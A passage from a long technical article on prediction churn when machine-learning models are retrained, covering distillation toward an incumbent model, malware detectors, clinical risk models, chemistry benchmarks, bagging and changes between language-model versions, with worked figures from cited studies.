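| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.013 | 0.718 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.382 | 0.500 |

Moving halfway from the old model's predictions to the truth achieves 73% of the possible reduction in loss, with only 21% of the divergence from the old model that moving all the way would cause. A moderate λ is therefore often a good compromise.

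The true probability p is unknown, but the training labels are samples from it. With λ at 0.5, the target for a malicious file of this kind is half the label of 1 plus half the incumbent's 0.4, or 0.7, and the target for a harmless one is 0.2. If 80% of the files are malicious, the targets average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the blend. Training on this mix of labels and probabilities is ordinary distillation, with the incumbent as the teacher. A team can train one candidate for each of several values of λ and keep the most accurate one that stays under the team's churn limit.

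The equivalence holds for divergence, but not for the share of changed labels. In the table, the label changes somewhere between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, but the same divergence on a file that the incumbent scored at 0.05 would not change the label. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) limits the share of changed labels directly and meets that limit by adjusting a model's outputs after training. The best solution is then quite different from a blend. If the true probabilities were known, a team would change the labels that gain the most accuracy until it had used up the allowed share, and keep the rest. If the incumbent labels two files harmless and their true probabilities of being malicious are 0.95 and 0.55, changing the first label gains 0.9 expected correct answers, and changing the second gains 0.1.

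### When relabelling is biased

The 2016 method differs from distillation only on the examples that the incumbent gets wrong, where it uses only the true label. Jiang and colleagues proved that the method can make the candidate differ from an incumbent that is already perfect.

Suppose 60 of every 100 similar files are malicious, the incumbent correctly gives each a 60% chance of being malicious, and α and ε are both 1. On the 60 malicious files the incumbent's label is right, so the target is its 60% prediction. On the 40 harmless files its label is wrong, so the target is 0%. The targets average 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the candidate changes the label from malicious to harmless. With distillation, the targets average 60% for any λ.

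Jiang and colleagues say that the bias disappears only if the method ignores the incumbent or the incumbent is always certain. But their own formula also gives exactly 60% whenever ε = 1 − α, as it does when both are 0.5, the setting Cormier and colleagues used. If a team raises α to 0.9 to reduce churn much further but leaves ε at 0.5, the result is 48%, which again changes the label. The older method can therefore work well, but ε has to be lowered as α is raised.

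### Tests across architectures

Jiang and colleagues trained an incumbent on 1,000 examples, added another 1,000, and trained candidates on all 2,000. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of data and network. They compared methods by each one's lowest churn among the settings that were at least as accurate as ordinary training from scratch. The table shows some of the results as percentages of test inputs whose predicted label changed. A dash means no setting was accurate enough.

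| Data | Network | Ordinary training | Start from incumbent's weights | Co-distillation | 2016 relabelling | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | Fully connected | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Electricity prices | Fully connected | 18.2 | 17.5 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 9.0 |
| Letters | Fully connected | 23.0 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 16.9 |
| Fashion MNIST | Convolutional | 18.5 | – | 16.5 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
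| SVHN | Convolutional | 32.1 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 52.0 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 29.1 |

Co-distillation helped much less here because it does not penalize disagreement with the incumbent. Starting from the incumbent's weights also helped little, which suggests that 1,000 new examples are enough to move a network far from where it began.

Distillation had the lowest churn in 79% of 200 combinations of network and celebrity-portrait task, in every comparison using ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in most of those using transformers on film reviews. With only 100 initial examples, it had the lowest churn in just 52% of the comparisons for fully connected networks and 48% for the MNIST-like collections, probably because an incumbent trained on so few examples is a poor teacher.

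The training sets were small, and the candidates were trained on twice as much data as the incumbent, so churn was far higher than in most commercial updates. Jiang and colleagues also chose the best λ from averages over 100 runs, while a team that makes one update has to choose it from a few runs.

### Does the candidate inherit the incumbent's mistakes?

The more confident an incumbent's mistake, the larger λ must be to correct it. In the example with a true probability of 0.8 and an incumbent at 0.4, the candidate corrects the label only if λ is above 0.25. If the incumbent had predicted 0.05, λ would have to be above 0.6. More data does not help, because the blend falls short of p by (1 − λ)(p − g) however many examples there are. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes the same pattern in ordinary distillation. If the teacher misses some structure in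 the problem, the student's predictions can keep getting closer to the teacher's while its error on the real task stops falling.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured this copying in over 4,000 models. They gave students the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher and compared them with networks trained without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained without a teacher gave a different label from the teacher on 19.6% of test photographs. A student trained with 90% of the training weight on the teacher's predictions differed on 13.6%. Agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on photographs the teacher got wrong, and by far less on those it got right.

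That result is less damaging than it sounds, because independently trained networks already agree on most correct answers, which leaves more room for agreement to rise on the wrong ones. The student was also slightly more accurate than the independent networks (64.2% against 64.0%), so it had mostly replaced its own errors with the teacher's. Replacing the teacher's predictions with an even spread over all labels raised accuracy further, to 65.7%, but led to more disagreement (24.0%).

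In the same experiments, a teacher trained without heavy data augmentation labelled 99.98% of its training photographs correctly, and distilling from it lowered disagreement only from 15.3% to 15.1%. Its predictions on those photographs were almost identical to the labels, so they gave the new model almost no extra information. The 19.6% and 13.6% figures come from a teacher trained with augmentation, which labelled only 84% of its training photographs correctly. Distilling on the old data alone is therefore likely to reduce churn little if the model in service has memorized that data.

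Students can also pick up new mistakes from their teachers. *ErrOPD* (2026) fine-tuned teacher language models to end a list one item early, an error that the student models almost never made on their own. A forward KL penalty, which weights differences by the teacher's probabilities, transmitted the error within 42 training steps, but reverse KL, which weights them by the student's, did not. The churn limit in Jiang and colleagues' theorem uses the forward direction. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations hallucinated more than models of the same size trained on the original data, but also coped better with low-quality training examples.

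### Why accuracy can still rise

Training labels are noisy, so blending them with the incumbent's predicted probabilities can make the new model more accurate. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the training set has n examples of the same kind. If ordinary training reproduces the share of positive labels among them, its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n, or 0.16/n. An equal blend of the labels and an incumbent's prediction of 0.7 cuts this random error to a quarter, 0.04/n, but adds a fixed error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The blend has the lower average error when n is below 48. If the incumbent predicts 0.4, the fixed error is 0.04, and the blend is better only when n is below 3.

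Whether the errors a candidate inherits outweigh the benefits of anchoring depends on how good the incumbent is and how much new evidence there is for each kind of input. Anchoring helps most where the incumbent is roughly right and examples are scarce. It does harm where the world has changed or the candidate has a useful new feature.

The case for training a new model to agree with the old one is stronger when some of the training data is mislabelled. If some photographs of cats carry the label "dog" but the old model still classifies them as cats, its predictions are more accurate than the labels. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) trained students on the teacher's probabilities alone and found that their advantage over the teacher grew with the share of corrupted labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024)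 proved that, with noisy labels, even retraining a model on its own predicted labels can improve it. Both results fit Krisiloff's explanation for FireEye's gain.

### Copying only the right answers

Yan and colleagues tried to avoid inherited errors with focal distillation, which gives more weight to training examples that the old model got right:

penalty = (α + β if the old model was right, α if it was wrong) × distance between the two models' outputs

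Jiang and colleagues' results seem to count against this. On the phishing data and one portrait task, they gradually replaced the blended targets with true labels on the examples the incumbent got wrong, and churn at equal accuracy steadily rose. But they counted all churn, so a new model scored better for repeating the incumbent's mistakes, which doesn't help an operator who cares only about negative flips.

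Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, applied focal distillation to neural networks that detect malicious phone apps. Antivirus companies see hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, so the team updated each detector once for every three months of data, training it only on the newest apps. The table shows the share of malware that the detector caught before an update but missed after it, the share that it caught overall, and F1, which combines the share caught overall with the share of alarms that were correct.

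| Data | Update method | Malware newly missed | Malware caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Newest data | 3.2% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| ELSA | Newest data, focal distillation | 1.1% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| ELSA | All data so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| TESSERACT | Newest data | 2.9% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| TESSERACT | Newest data, focal distillation | 1.8% | 81.3% | 88.0% |
| TESSERACT | All data so far | 0.5% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

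On ELSA, distillation removed two-thirds of the new misses with almost no downside. On TESSERACT, it prevented about 1.2 points of new misses per update, but the detector caught 3.6 points less malware overall, which leaves the people it protects worse off. Focal distillation again copied some wrong answers, because with the team's settings of α = 1 and β = 0.5, an old mistake still got two-thirds of the weight of a correct answer. Training on all the data was clearly better where it was feasible.

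Adding new classes also makes a model lose correct predictions on the old ones, because the two sets compete. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) trained an old model on half of ImageNet's classes and a new one on all 1,000. The method distils from two teachers, the old model and a freshly trained one that covers every class. It also adds a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores during training, so an old class needs a higher score to be predicted. Removing the bonus after training leaves the old classes with a wider margin over the new ones.

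The negative flip rate was 9.2% with ordinary retraining, 8.1% with focal distillation from the old model, and 6.1% with this method. The overall error rate stayed at about 33%. The error rate on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Old and new classes each make up half of the test set, so the error rate on the new classes must have risen from about 37% to 41%. The method therefore moved errors from old classes to new ones as well as preventing flips.

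### Agreement without a penalty

Other methods leave the training loss unchanged. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averages the weights of several models into one network. Averaging several new models this way reduced negative flips as much as averaging their predictions, but only one network has to be run.

For boosted trees like FireEye's, independently trained models become more alike as trees are added. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* gives an upper bound on the average squared difference between two such models' predictions, and the bound is inversely proportional to the number of boosting rounds. Capping the combined size of the trees' contributions lowers the bound further but can reduce accuracy.

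*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts with a model that answers questions about images and adds the ability to decline unanswerable ones. The updated system can only give the existing model's answer or abstain, and the paper uses held-out images to set an abstention threshold that limits the loss of correct answers. The update therefore cannot introduce new wrong answers or correct old ones.

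## Retrained models in medicine and chemistry

Training a new model to agree with the old one assumes that the old one is worth copying. Hospitals and chemistry laboratories often train a model from scratch on a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and each patient or molecule gets the prediction from a single training run. A different random seed or a different sample of cases might have changed that prediction. Which remedy is worthwhile depends on which of these two matters more.

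### Similar scores, different patients

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 copies of a recurrent network, a design for sequential data, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their average AUROC on the test patients was 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so performance gave little basis for choosing between them. Yet for some patients, the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. Two runs would typically differ by much less than the extremes of 200, but the range shows how much a patient's predicted risk can depend on the seed.

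The team then set each copy's threshold so that the copy caught 70% of deaths. The copies agreed on the decision for one patient but were badly split on another. Copies that did better on men tended to do worse on women (correlation −0.44), so a hospital that picks one copy may unknowingly favour one group.

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied risk scores used to rank patients, for example so that a care manager who can phone only a few each month can call those at highest risk. They trained ten copies of a small network on Stanford's records of 1.58 million people to predict emergency admissions in the next 30 days. About 3.4% of patient pairs changed places in the ranking between any two copies of the network, compared with 1.8% for logistic regression. For diabetes admissions, with only 701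 positive examples among 5 million, the figures were about 21% for the network and 5% for logistic regression.

Averaging ten networks reduced the share of swapped pairs for emergency admissions to 1.0%, lower than with logistic regression. Among the 30 highest-risk patients, the share of each sex varied by 10.0 percentage points between single networks and by 4.9 points between ensembles. The team simulated the monthly lists of high-risk patients from past records, and no care manager used them.

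### Small samples

Clinical statisticians have usually attributed instability to the sample of patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable: its average predicted risk, the spread of its risks, its predictions for subgroups, and its predictions for individuals. A model can be stable in the average and spread of its predicted risks but unstable in its predictions for individuals.

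They showed this with simulated patients, using one real predictor, ten irrelevant ones and a form of logistic regression that drops weak predictors. They built 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 patients. For a person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 385 patients per sample, the minimum the usual sample-size rules recommend here, the average risk and the calibration curves stabilized, but individual risks still varied widely.

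A real developer has only one sample, so Riley and Collins recommend drawing at least 200 bootstrap samples of the same size from it. The developer repeats the whole model-building process on each and compares every patient's new predictions with the original one. Riley and Collins tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of 40,830 patients died within 30 days. With all the patients, a person's estimated risk from logistic regression changed by 0.27 percentage points on average. With a random 300 patients, it changed by 3 points on average, and someone with an original estimate of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%. The average change was about 11 times as large with the smaller sample, close to the square root of the ratio between the sample sizes, as sampling theory predicts.

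Routine modelling choices also affected churn. On 752 patients, the risks predicted by a random forest with default settings moved by 4.7 points on average, and limiting the depth of its trees reduced this to 1.9. Setting aside 300 patients to recalibrate the forest raised the average back to 4.5, mainly because it left fewer patients for training.

### Changing the seed or changing the sample

Riley and Collins's procedure doesn't separate the effect of a new sample from the effect of a new seed. Miller and Blume separated the two by running two versions of the same experiment. In one, they drew a new training set for each of 100 retraining runs. In the other, they kept one training set and changed only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the batches. They tested all models on the same 10,000 cases.

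The simulated patients had known true risks, which depended on three of five recorded features. The models performed almost equally well by the usual measures. With 500 training cases and a new sample each time, average cross-entropy loss ranged from 0.520 to 0.536 across the types of model, and accuracy from 72.4% to 73.8%. With 5,000 cases, the losses all fell between 0.517 and 0.520.

The table covers patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%. Each cell gives the width of the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks, in percentage points, followed by the flip rate.

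| Model (number of weights) | New sample, 500 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New sample, 5,000 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact solver (6) | 26.0 / 30% | 0 / 0% | 8.1 / 10% | 0 / 0% |
| Logistic regression, random batches (6) | 24.0 / 28% | 8.3 / 6% | 11.4 / 13% | 10.5 / 10% |
| Network, one hidden layer (281) | 38.9 / 37% | 10.7 / 8% | 12.8 / 14% | 6.9 / 5% |
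| Network, two hidden layers (33,841) | 49.1 / 40% | 13.7 / 6% | 15.4 / 16% | 9.3 / 7% |

Miller and Blume conclude that for large networks, the seed alone can change a patient's predicted risk by an amount comparable to a new training set. That is reasonable at 5,000 cases, where the larger network's range is 9.3 points from the seed and 15.4 from a new sample. It is too strong at 500 cases, where the ranges are 13.7 and 49.1 points.

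Ten times as much data narrowed the new-sample range by a factor of 3.2, almost exactly the square root of ten, but narrowed the new-seed range by a factor of only 1.5. Both kinds of instability fall as a hospital collects more cases, but the seed accounts for a growing share of what remains.

Miller and Blume attribute the variation to the surplus of weights in large networks, and their networks did vary more than logistic regression fitted with an exact solver. But with 5,000 training cases, the widest new-seed range in their table belongs to a logistic regression with six weights, trained on random batches. Its loss surface has a single minimum, so the runs must have stopped at different points around it. The training algorithm can therefore cause as much variation as the size of the model, and for a model this simple an exact solver removes that variation. The new-seed ranges also come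 from one fixed training set of each size, and another set might have given somewhat different ranges.

### Treatment thresholds

Variation in a patient's predicted risk changes their treatment only if the predictions cross a threshold. When the larger network was retrained on a new sample of 500 cases each time, its predictions for simulated patients with a true risk of 20% to 30% covered a range of 41 percentage points, but the flip rate for these patients was only 2%. For patients close to the threshold, the flip rate was 40%, near the 50% expected from a coin toss.

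The threshold's position can therefore matter more than the amount of variation. On the GUSTO-I records, Miller and Blume set it at 7%, the overall death rate. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression, and they varied most for high-risk patients. But a patient whose estimate moves between 25% and 45% stays above 7%, so the decision to treat doesn't change. The estimate may still matter to a doctor who has to tell a family how serious the patient's condition is.

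Riley and Collins make the same argument about recurring blood clots, where doctors may continue anticoagulant drugs if the predicted risk is above a threshold between 3% and 20%. Moderate instability in predicted risks above 50% would rarely change that decision. They also note that an unstable model can still benefit patients as a group, so the stability a hospital needs depends on how it uses the model.

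A low threshold can also magnify small differences. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein, and used a threshold of 2% because a missed clot can kill. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights and so pulls predictions toward the average) and a neural network all had an AUROC of 0.84. One patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% with the network and 2.8% with ridge regression, so the patient would have had further tests only under ridge regression. Ordinary logistic regression put 31% of the patients without a clot below the threshold, and ridge regression put no patients below it. Here the differences come from the choice of method, but a retraining run that shifts risks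 by a point or two could have the same effect.

### Nine chemistry benchmarks

Chemists use classifiers to decide which molecules to make or test next. Prastalo and Jablonka trained a network with two hidden layers on each of nine collections of molecules and materials. They repeated this ten times with a new bootstrap sample of the same training pool and compared all 45 pairs of runs. They had started with 17 collections and kept those on which the network beat a constant guess of the commoner label by at least five points. (One of the excluded collections, on removing solvent from porous materials, beat it by 11.9 points and so seems to have met their rule.)

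The table shows the average gap in accuracy between two runs, in percentage points, followed by churn in percent for ordinary training and for four remedies.

| Task (training examples) | Accuracy gap | Ordinary | Five networks, same sample | Bagging, two networks | Bagging, five networks | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (304) | 4.1 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
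| Processing by the CYP2D6 enzyme (427) | 4.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| P-glycoprotein, a drug transporter (780) | 2.0 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Blocking the BACE enzyme (968) | 1.8 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Light-emitting molecules (1,007) | 1.3 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Heat stability of porous materials (1,251) | 1.5 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Blood–brain barrier, first set (1,300) | 1.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
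| Blood–brain barrier, second set (1,305) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Mutations in bacteria (4,658) | 1.6 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

On every task, churn was at least three times the gap in accuracy. The exact figures depend on which molecules are in the test set. With two other splits of the BACE data, ordinary churn was 12.5% and 18.1%.

In the three collections where one label is much rarer, predictions were less stable for molecules with that label. The predicted label changed between two runs for 25% of the molecules that CYP2D6 processes, compared with 8% of the others.

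A laboratory that can test only ten molecules cares about the top of the ranking. On the mutation data, the top-ten lists from two runs usually had no more than one molecule in common. The lists were still about equally good, because there were far more than ten strong candidates. Of the listed molecules, 89% did cause mutations, against 51% of the whole test set. The instability does waste effort if the laboratory has already prepared to test the old list.

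### Why averaging networks on the same data helped so little

Three common ways of smoothing out randomness in the weights had no reliable effect on churn. A deep ensemble averages several networks that start from different initial weights and, in this experiment, train on the same bootstrap sample. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and averages 20 predictions, each with different parts of the network turned off. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights at the end of each epoch in the second half of training and averages them into one network.

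None of these methods changes the training sample. If a sample happens to include several misleading molecules, all five networks in a deep ensemble learn from them, which affects their average too. Bagging, a method from the 1990s, gives each network its own bootstrap sample, so errors that come from any one sample tend to average out as well.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let D be the variance in a prediction due to the sample and S the variance due to the seed. Then, roughly,

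- one network has variance D + S
- a deep ensemble of five has variance D + S/5
- bagging with five networks has variance (D + S)/5

In Miller and Blume's larger network at 500 cases, the new-seed range was 28% as wide as the new-sample range, so S was about 8% of the total variance. A deep ensemble of five networks would then narrow the spread of predictions by only 3%, while bagging five would narrow it by 55%. In the chemistry experiments, deep ensembles cut churn by a median of about 3%, while bagging with five networks cut it by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy. On three other tasks, where the network predicted a number instead of a label, bagging reduced the average difference between runs by 29% to 32% with two networks and 55% to 58% with five, close to the 29% and 55% given by the formula.

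Prastalo and Jablonka drew the bootstrap samples for bagging from the full training pool, so five of them together contain about 99% of it. Two bagged models are therefore trained on nearly the same molecules, while two deep ensembles share only about 40% of the pool. With enough networks per model, bagging would bring churn to zero in this test whatever the quality of the data, since every model would average over the same pool. Bagging would probably still reduce churn for a laboratory that replaced its pool with new measurements, but by less than the published 40% to 54%, because the old and new models would not share a pool.

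### Twin-bootstrap

Prastalo and Jablonka also propose twin-bootstrap, which combines bagging with the penalty used in co-distillation. It trains two networks side by side:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples from the training pool and give one to each network.
2. At every step, take a batch from each sample and run both networks on both batches.
3. Train each network on the true labels of its own batch only.
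4. Add a penalty, λ times the symmetric KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, on both batches.
5. After training, keep both networks and average their predictions.

Each network therefore has to match its partner on molecules whose labels only the partner was trained on, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of its own sample. On the BACE data, the team chose the largest λ that kept accuracy within two points of ordinary training. This was 300, the largest value they tried, and they used it on the other eight collections.

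Twin-bootstrap takes about as much computation as bagging with two networks. It had lower churn than two-network bagging on seven of the eight other collections and tied with it on liver injury, which had only 76 test molecules. Across all nine collections, its median churn was 45% lower than that of two-network bagging. Bagging with five networks takes two and a half times as much computation, but twin-bootstrap still had lower churn on five of the eight.

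Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on the heat stability of porous materials, the task on which churn fell by the most points. Choosing λ separately for that task gave a value of about 15, which preserved accuracy but lowered churn by 9.2 points instead of 14.1. A λ of 300 was also far too strong for networks that started from pretrained weights, and it lowered the accuracy of ChemBERTa, a language model for molecules, by 11 to 18 points. On one of the blood–brain barrier collections, churn almost vanished because ChemBERTa gave nearly every molecule the more common label. With λ at 10, the method reduced churn on all six ChemBERTa tasks, by 1.3 to 5.4 points, and kept accuracy within two points. Bagging needs no such tuning and worked on every type of network the team tried.

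Prastalo and Jablonka credit the reduction in churn to the varied data, but one of their comparisons suggests that the penalty accounts for much of it. When both twins trained on the same bootstrap sample, churn fell by 5.3 points on average over 11 collections, compared with 7.7 points for twins trained on different samples. Deep ensembles, which also train on one sample but have no penalty, barely reduced churn. A strong penalty for disagreement seems to make a network less sensitive to its sample even when its twin trained on the same one.

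### One extra run as a warning

A laboratory that can't train enough models for bagging can still identify predictions that are likely to change with retraining. It trains one more model on another bootstrap sample, and a person then reviews the molecules on which the two models disagree. Prastalo and Jablonka found that reviewing the 30% of molecules ranked least stable would have caught 48% to 83% of the changes among ten runs, depending on the collection. Reviewing a random 30% would catch 30%.

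They also report a range of 58% to 100%, but that ranking used data from all ten runs, including the changes it was supposed to predict. The range is better read as the most any ranking could achieve. On the porous materials, even the ideal list covered only 58% of the changes, because they were spread over so many of the materials.

Looking for predictions close to 50% requires no second model, but it was a weaker guide to which predictions would change than disagreement between runs. The least certain 10% of predictions from one model included 21% to 47% of the changes, while the 10% with the most disagreement between runs included 25% to 60%. Neither method finds errors that every run makes.

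### Do the two studies disagree?

Miller and Blume warn that the seed matters about as much as the sample, while Prastalo and Jablonka treat the sample as the dominant cause of churn. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in data size, since the first conclusion is about 5,000 simulated patients and the second is mostly about 1,300 or fewer molecules. At 500 cases, the sample also dominates in Miller and Blume's figures, by about as much as the small effect of deep ensembles in chemistry would imply.

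The mutation data fit less well. With 4,658 molecules, close to Miller and Blume's larger sample, the simple variance model predicts that a deep ensemble would cut churn by about 16%, but the ensemble cut it by 4%. A likely reason is that the effect of sample size depends on the difficulty of the problem. Miller and Blume's patients had five features, while each molecule had 2,048, so several thousand molecules may still be a small sample. Model size explains less, since the chemistry network had roughly 590,000 weights, about 17 times as many as Miller and Blume's larger network, and the seed still seems to have mattered little.

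Miller and Blume compared the effect of the seed with that of the sample directly, mainly by the width of risk ranges. Prastalo and Jablonka counted changed labels and did not retrain on the same sample with different seeds, so their evidence about seeds is indirect. Label changes also depend on the threshold. In the two-hidden-layer network at 5,000 cases, the seed accounts for 60% of the new-sample variation measured by range width, but only 44% measured by flip rate.

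Lopez-Martinez and colleagues' success with averaging fits this account. They kept the training data fixed, so only the seed and the hardware varied, and a deep ensemble removes that variation. Their result doesn't show that the list of high-risk patients would have stayed the same with a new sample of records. The seed matters a great deal for image classifiers trained on larger collections. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, copies trained on the same photographs disagreed almost as often as copies trained on different ones.

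Miller and Blume used simulated patients and the records of a trial published in 1993, and no doctor acted on the predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka simulated laboratories that picked ten molecules one at a time and retrained the model after each, using data where the answers were already known. Bagging made the outcome more consistent on two of three such tasks. Neither study involved a deployed system. In a real hospital, a doctor may overrule a borderline score, and in a real laboratory, the results of one round change the training data for the next, so the share of changed labels could overstate or understate the harm.

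A team can measure how much of its model's churn comes from the random seed and how much from the choice of training data by training, say, ten copies on the same data with different seeds and ten more on bootstrap samples. If the two groups vary by similar amounts, averaging several networks trained on all the data will remove much of the churn. If the bootstrap group varies far more, the team needs more cases, a simpler model or a method such as bagging.

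## Language models replaced by newer versions

A business that builds a classifier or a grader on another company's language model can't train ten more copies of the model to see which predictions change, as a hospital that trains its own model can. It sends the provider instructions, called a prompt, with each input and gets an answer back. A new version from the provider may differ in its training data, training method and network size, but the business sees only that some answers are different.

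Part of that difference comes from the provider's deliberate changes and part from the chance variation between any two training runs. Separating the two would require training the same version several times, which few can afford. *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models built for research, has only one copy of each model because its developers estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds for each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that late in training the predictions of larger models became more alike again across seeds, while those of smaller models never did. Extrapolating from this, seeds may matter less for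 commercial models, which are much larger.

### Fine-tuning one language model with different seeds

Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat, and it is the closest match to retraining an image classifier from one recipe. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. They averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of runs, and churn is 100% minus that figure. These are seven of the tasks:

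| Task | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.2 | 3.2% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.1 | 4.0% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.2 | 5.2% |
| WiC: does a word keep its meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.8 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC: is this answer about a passage right? | 79.0% | 12.2 | 23.8% |
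| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 69.6% | 18.2 | 28.2% |
| COPA: which is the likelier cause or effect? | 73.2% | 12.8 | 32.4% |

On the last three tasks, accuracy varies too much between runs for these to be examples of equally accurate models that disagree. The standard deviation is 12 to 18 points (the paper calls it a variance, but the formula takes a square root). Four runs at 85% and one at 55% would give almost exactly MultiRC's average and standard deviation. Most of the churn on these tasks probably comes from runs that failed to learn.

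On BoolQ, where all the runs did equally well, churn was only about a third of the error rate. Two runs both got about 12 of every 100 questions wrong, and each missed only about three more that the other got right. This fits the idea that copies with the same pretraining inherit the same mistakes. The published figures for MRPC, a paraphrase task, are not usable because they are inconsistent. Reported accuracy was 90.3%, but two runs were both right on only 52.3% of examples, and two models that accurate must both be right on more than 80%.

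*The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. Copies with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds had churn below 10% on most tasks. Changing the pretraining seed as well raised churn by an average of one or two percentage points on familiar inputs, and from 12% to 18% on unfamiliar sentence pairs designed so that simple shortcuts fail.

Retraining a classifier with the same random seed may still change its predictions. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers to detect unsafe prompts, some by adjusting all the weights and some with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Rerunning full fine-tuning reproduced the original probabilities exactly, but rerunning LoRA with the same seed changed the label on 132 of 1,709 test prompts (7.7%).

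Seeds can also change a fine-tuned model's average behaviour. In one case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored 0.73 for complying with harmful requests with one seed and 0.82 with another. With 40% of the training labels deliberately flipped, one Llama-2 model in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) lost no accuracy, another lost 11% and a third collapsed.

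Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, looked for a way to find unstable predictions without repeating the fine-tuning. They trained language models on records such as credit applications, written out as sentences, and found that the models' decision boundaries were ragged, even in regions where the models should have been confident. A high probability was therefore a poor sign of a stable label. Their measure makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, and looks at the resulting probabilities:

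local stability = average probability nearby − average gap between the original probability and the nearby ones

Suppose a model gives one applicant a 90% chance of repaying, and the nearby probabilities are 85% and 95%. Local stability is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the nearby probabilities are 35% and 95%, local stability is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, although the prediction is still 90%. On six public data sets, local stability tracked agreement between fine-tuned models better than confidence did. Calculating it requires access to the model's internal representation of the input, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

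### Separating a new version from random answers

Temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words, affects how much its answers vary between attempts. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a customer who asks that question once before an update and once after has a 25% chance of seeing a negative flip (a right answer that becomes wrong), even if the model hasn't changed.

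The simplest way to remove sampling noise is to set the temperature to zero, as Sheng and Lu did when comparing model versions. But a tiny change in probability can then cause a negative flip, as it can with a decision threshold.

The alternative is to ask each question many times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The "reliable change index" is the change in a question's share of right answers divided by the typical size of a change due to noise. Only a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real change, so a drop from six right answers in ten to five would not normally count.

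A third method is to run the same version twice on all the inputs and treat the rate of disagreement between the two runs as a noise floor. Disagreement between versions is evidence of a real change only if it exceeds that floor. The method suits graders particularly well because a customer can use it without knowing the right answers.

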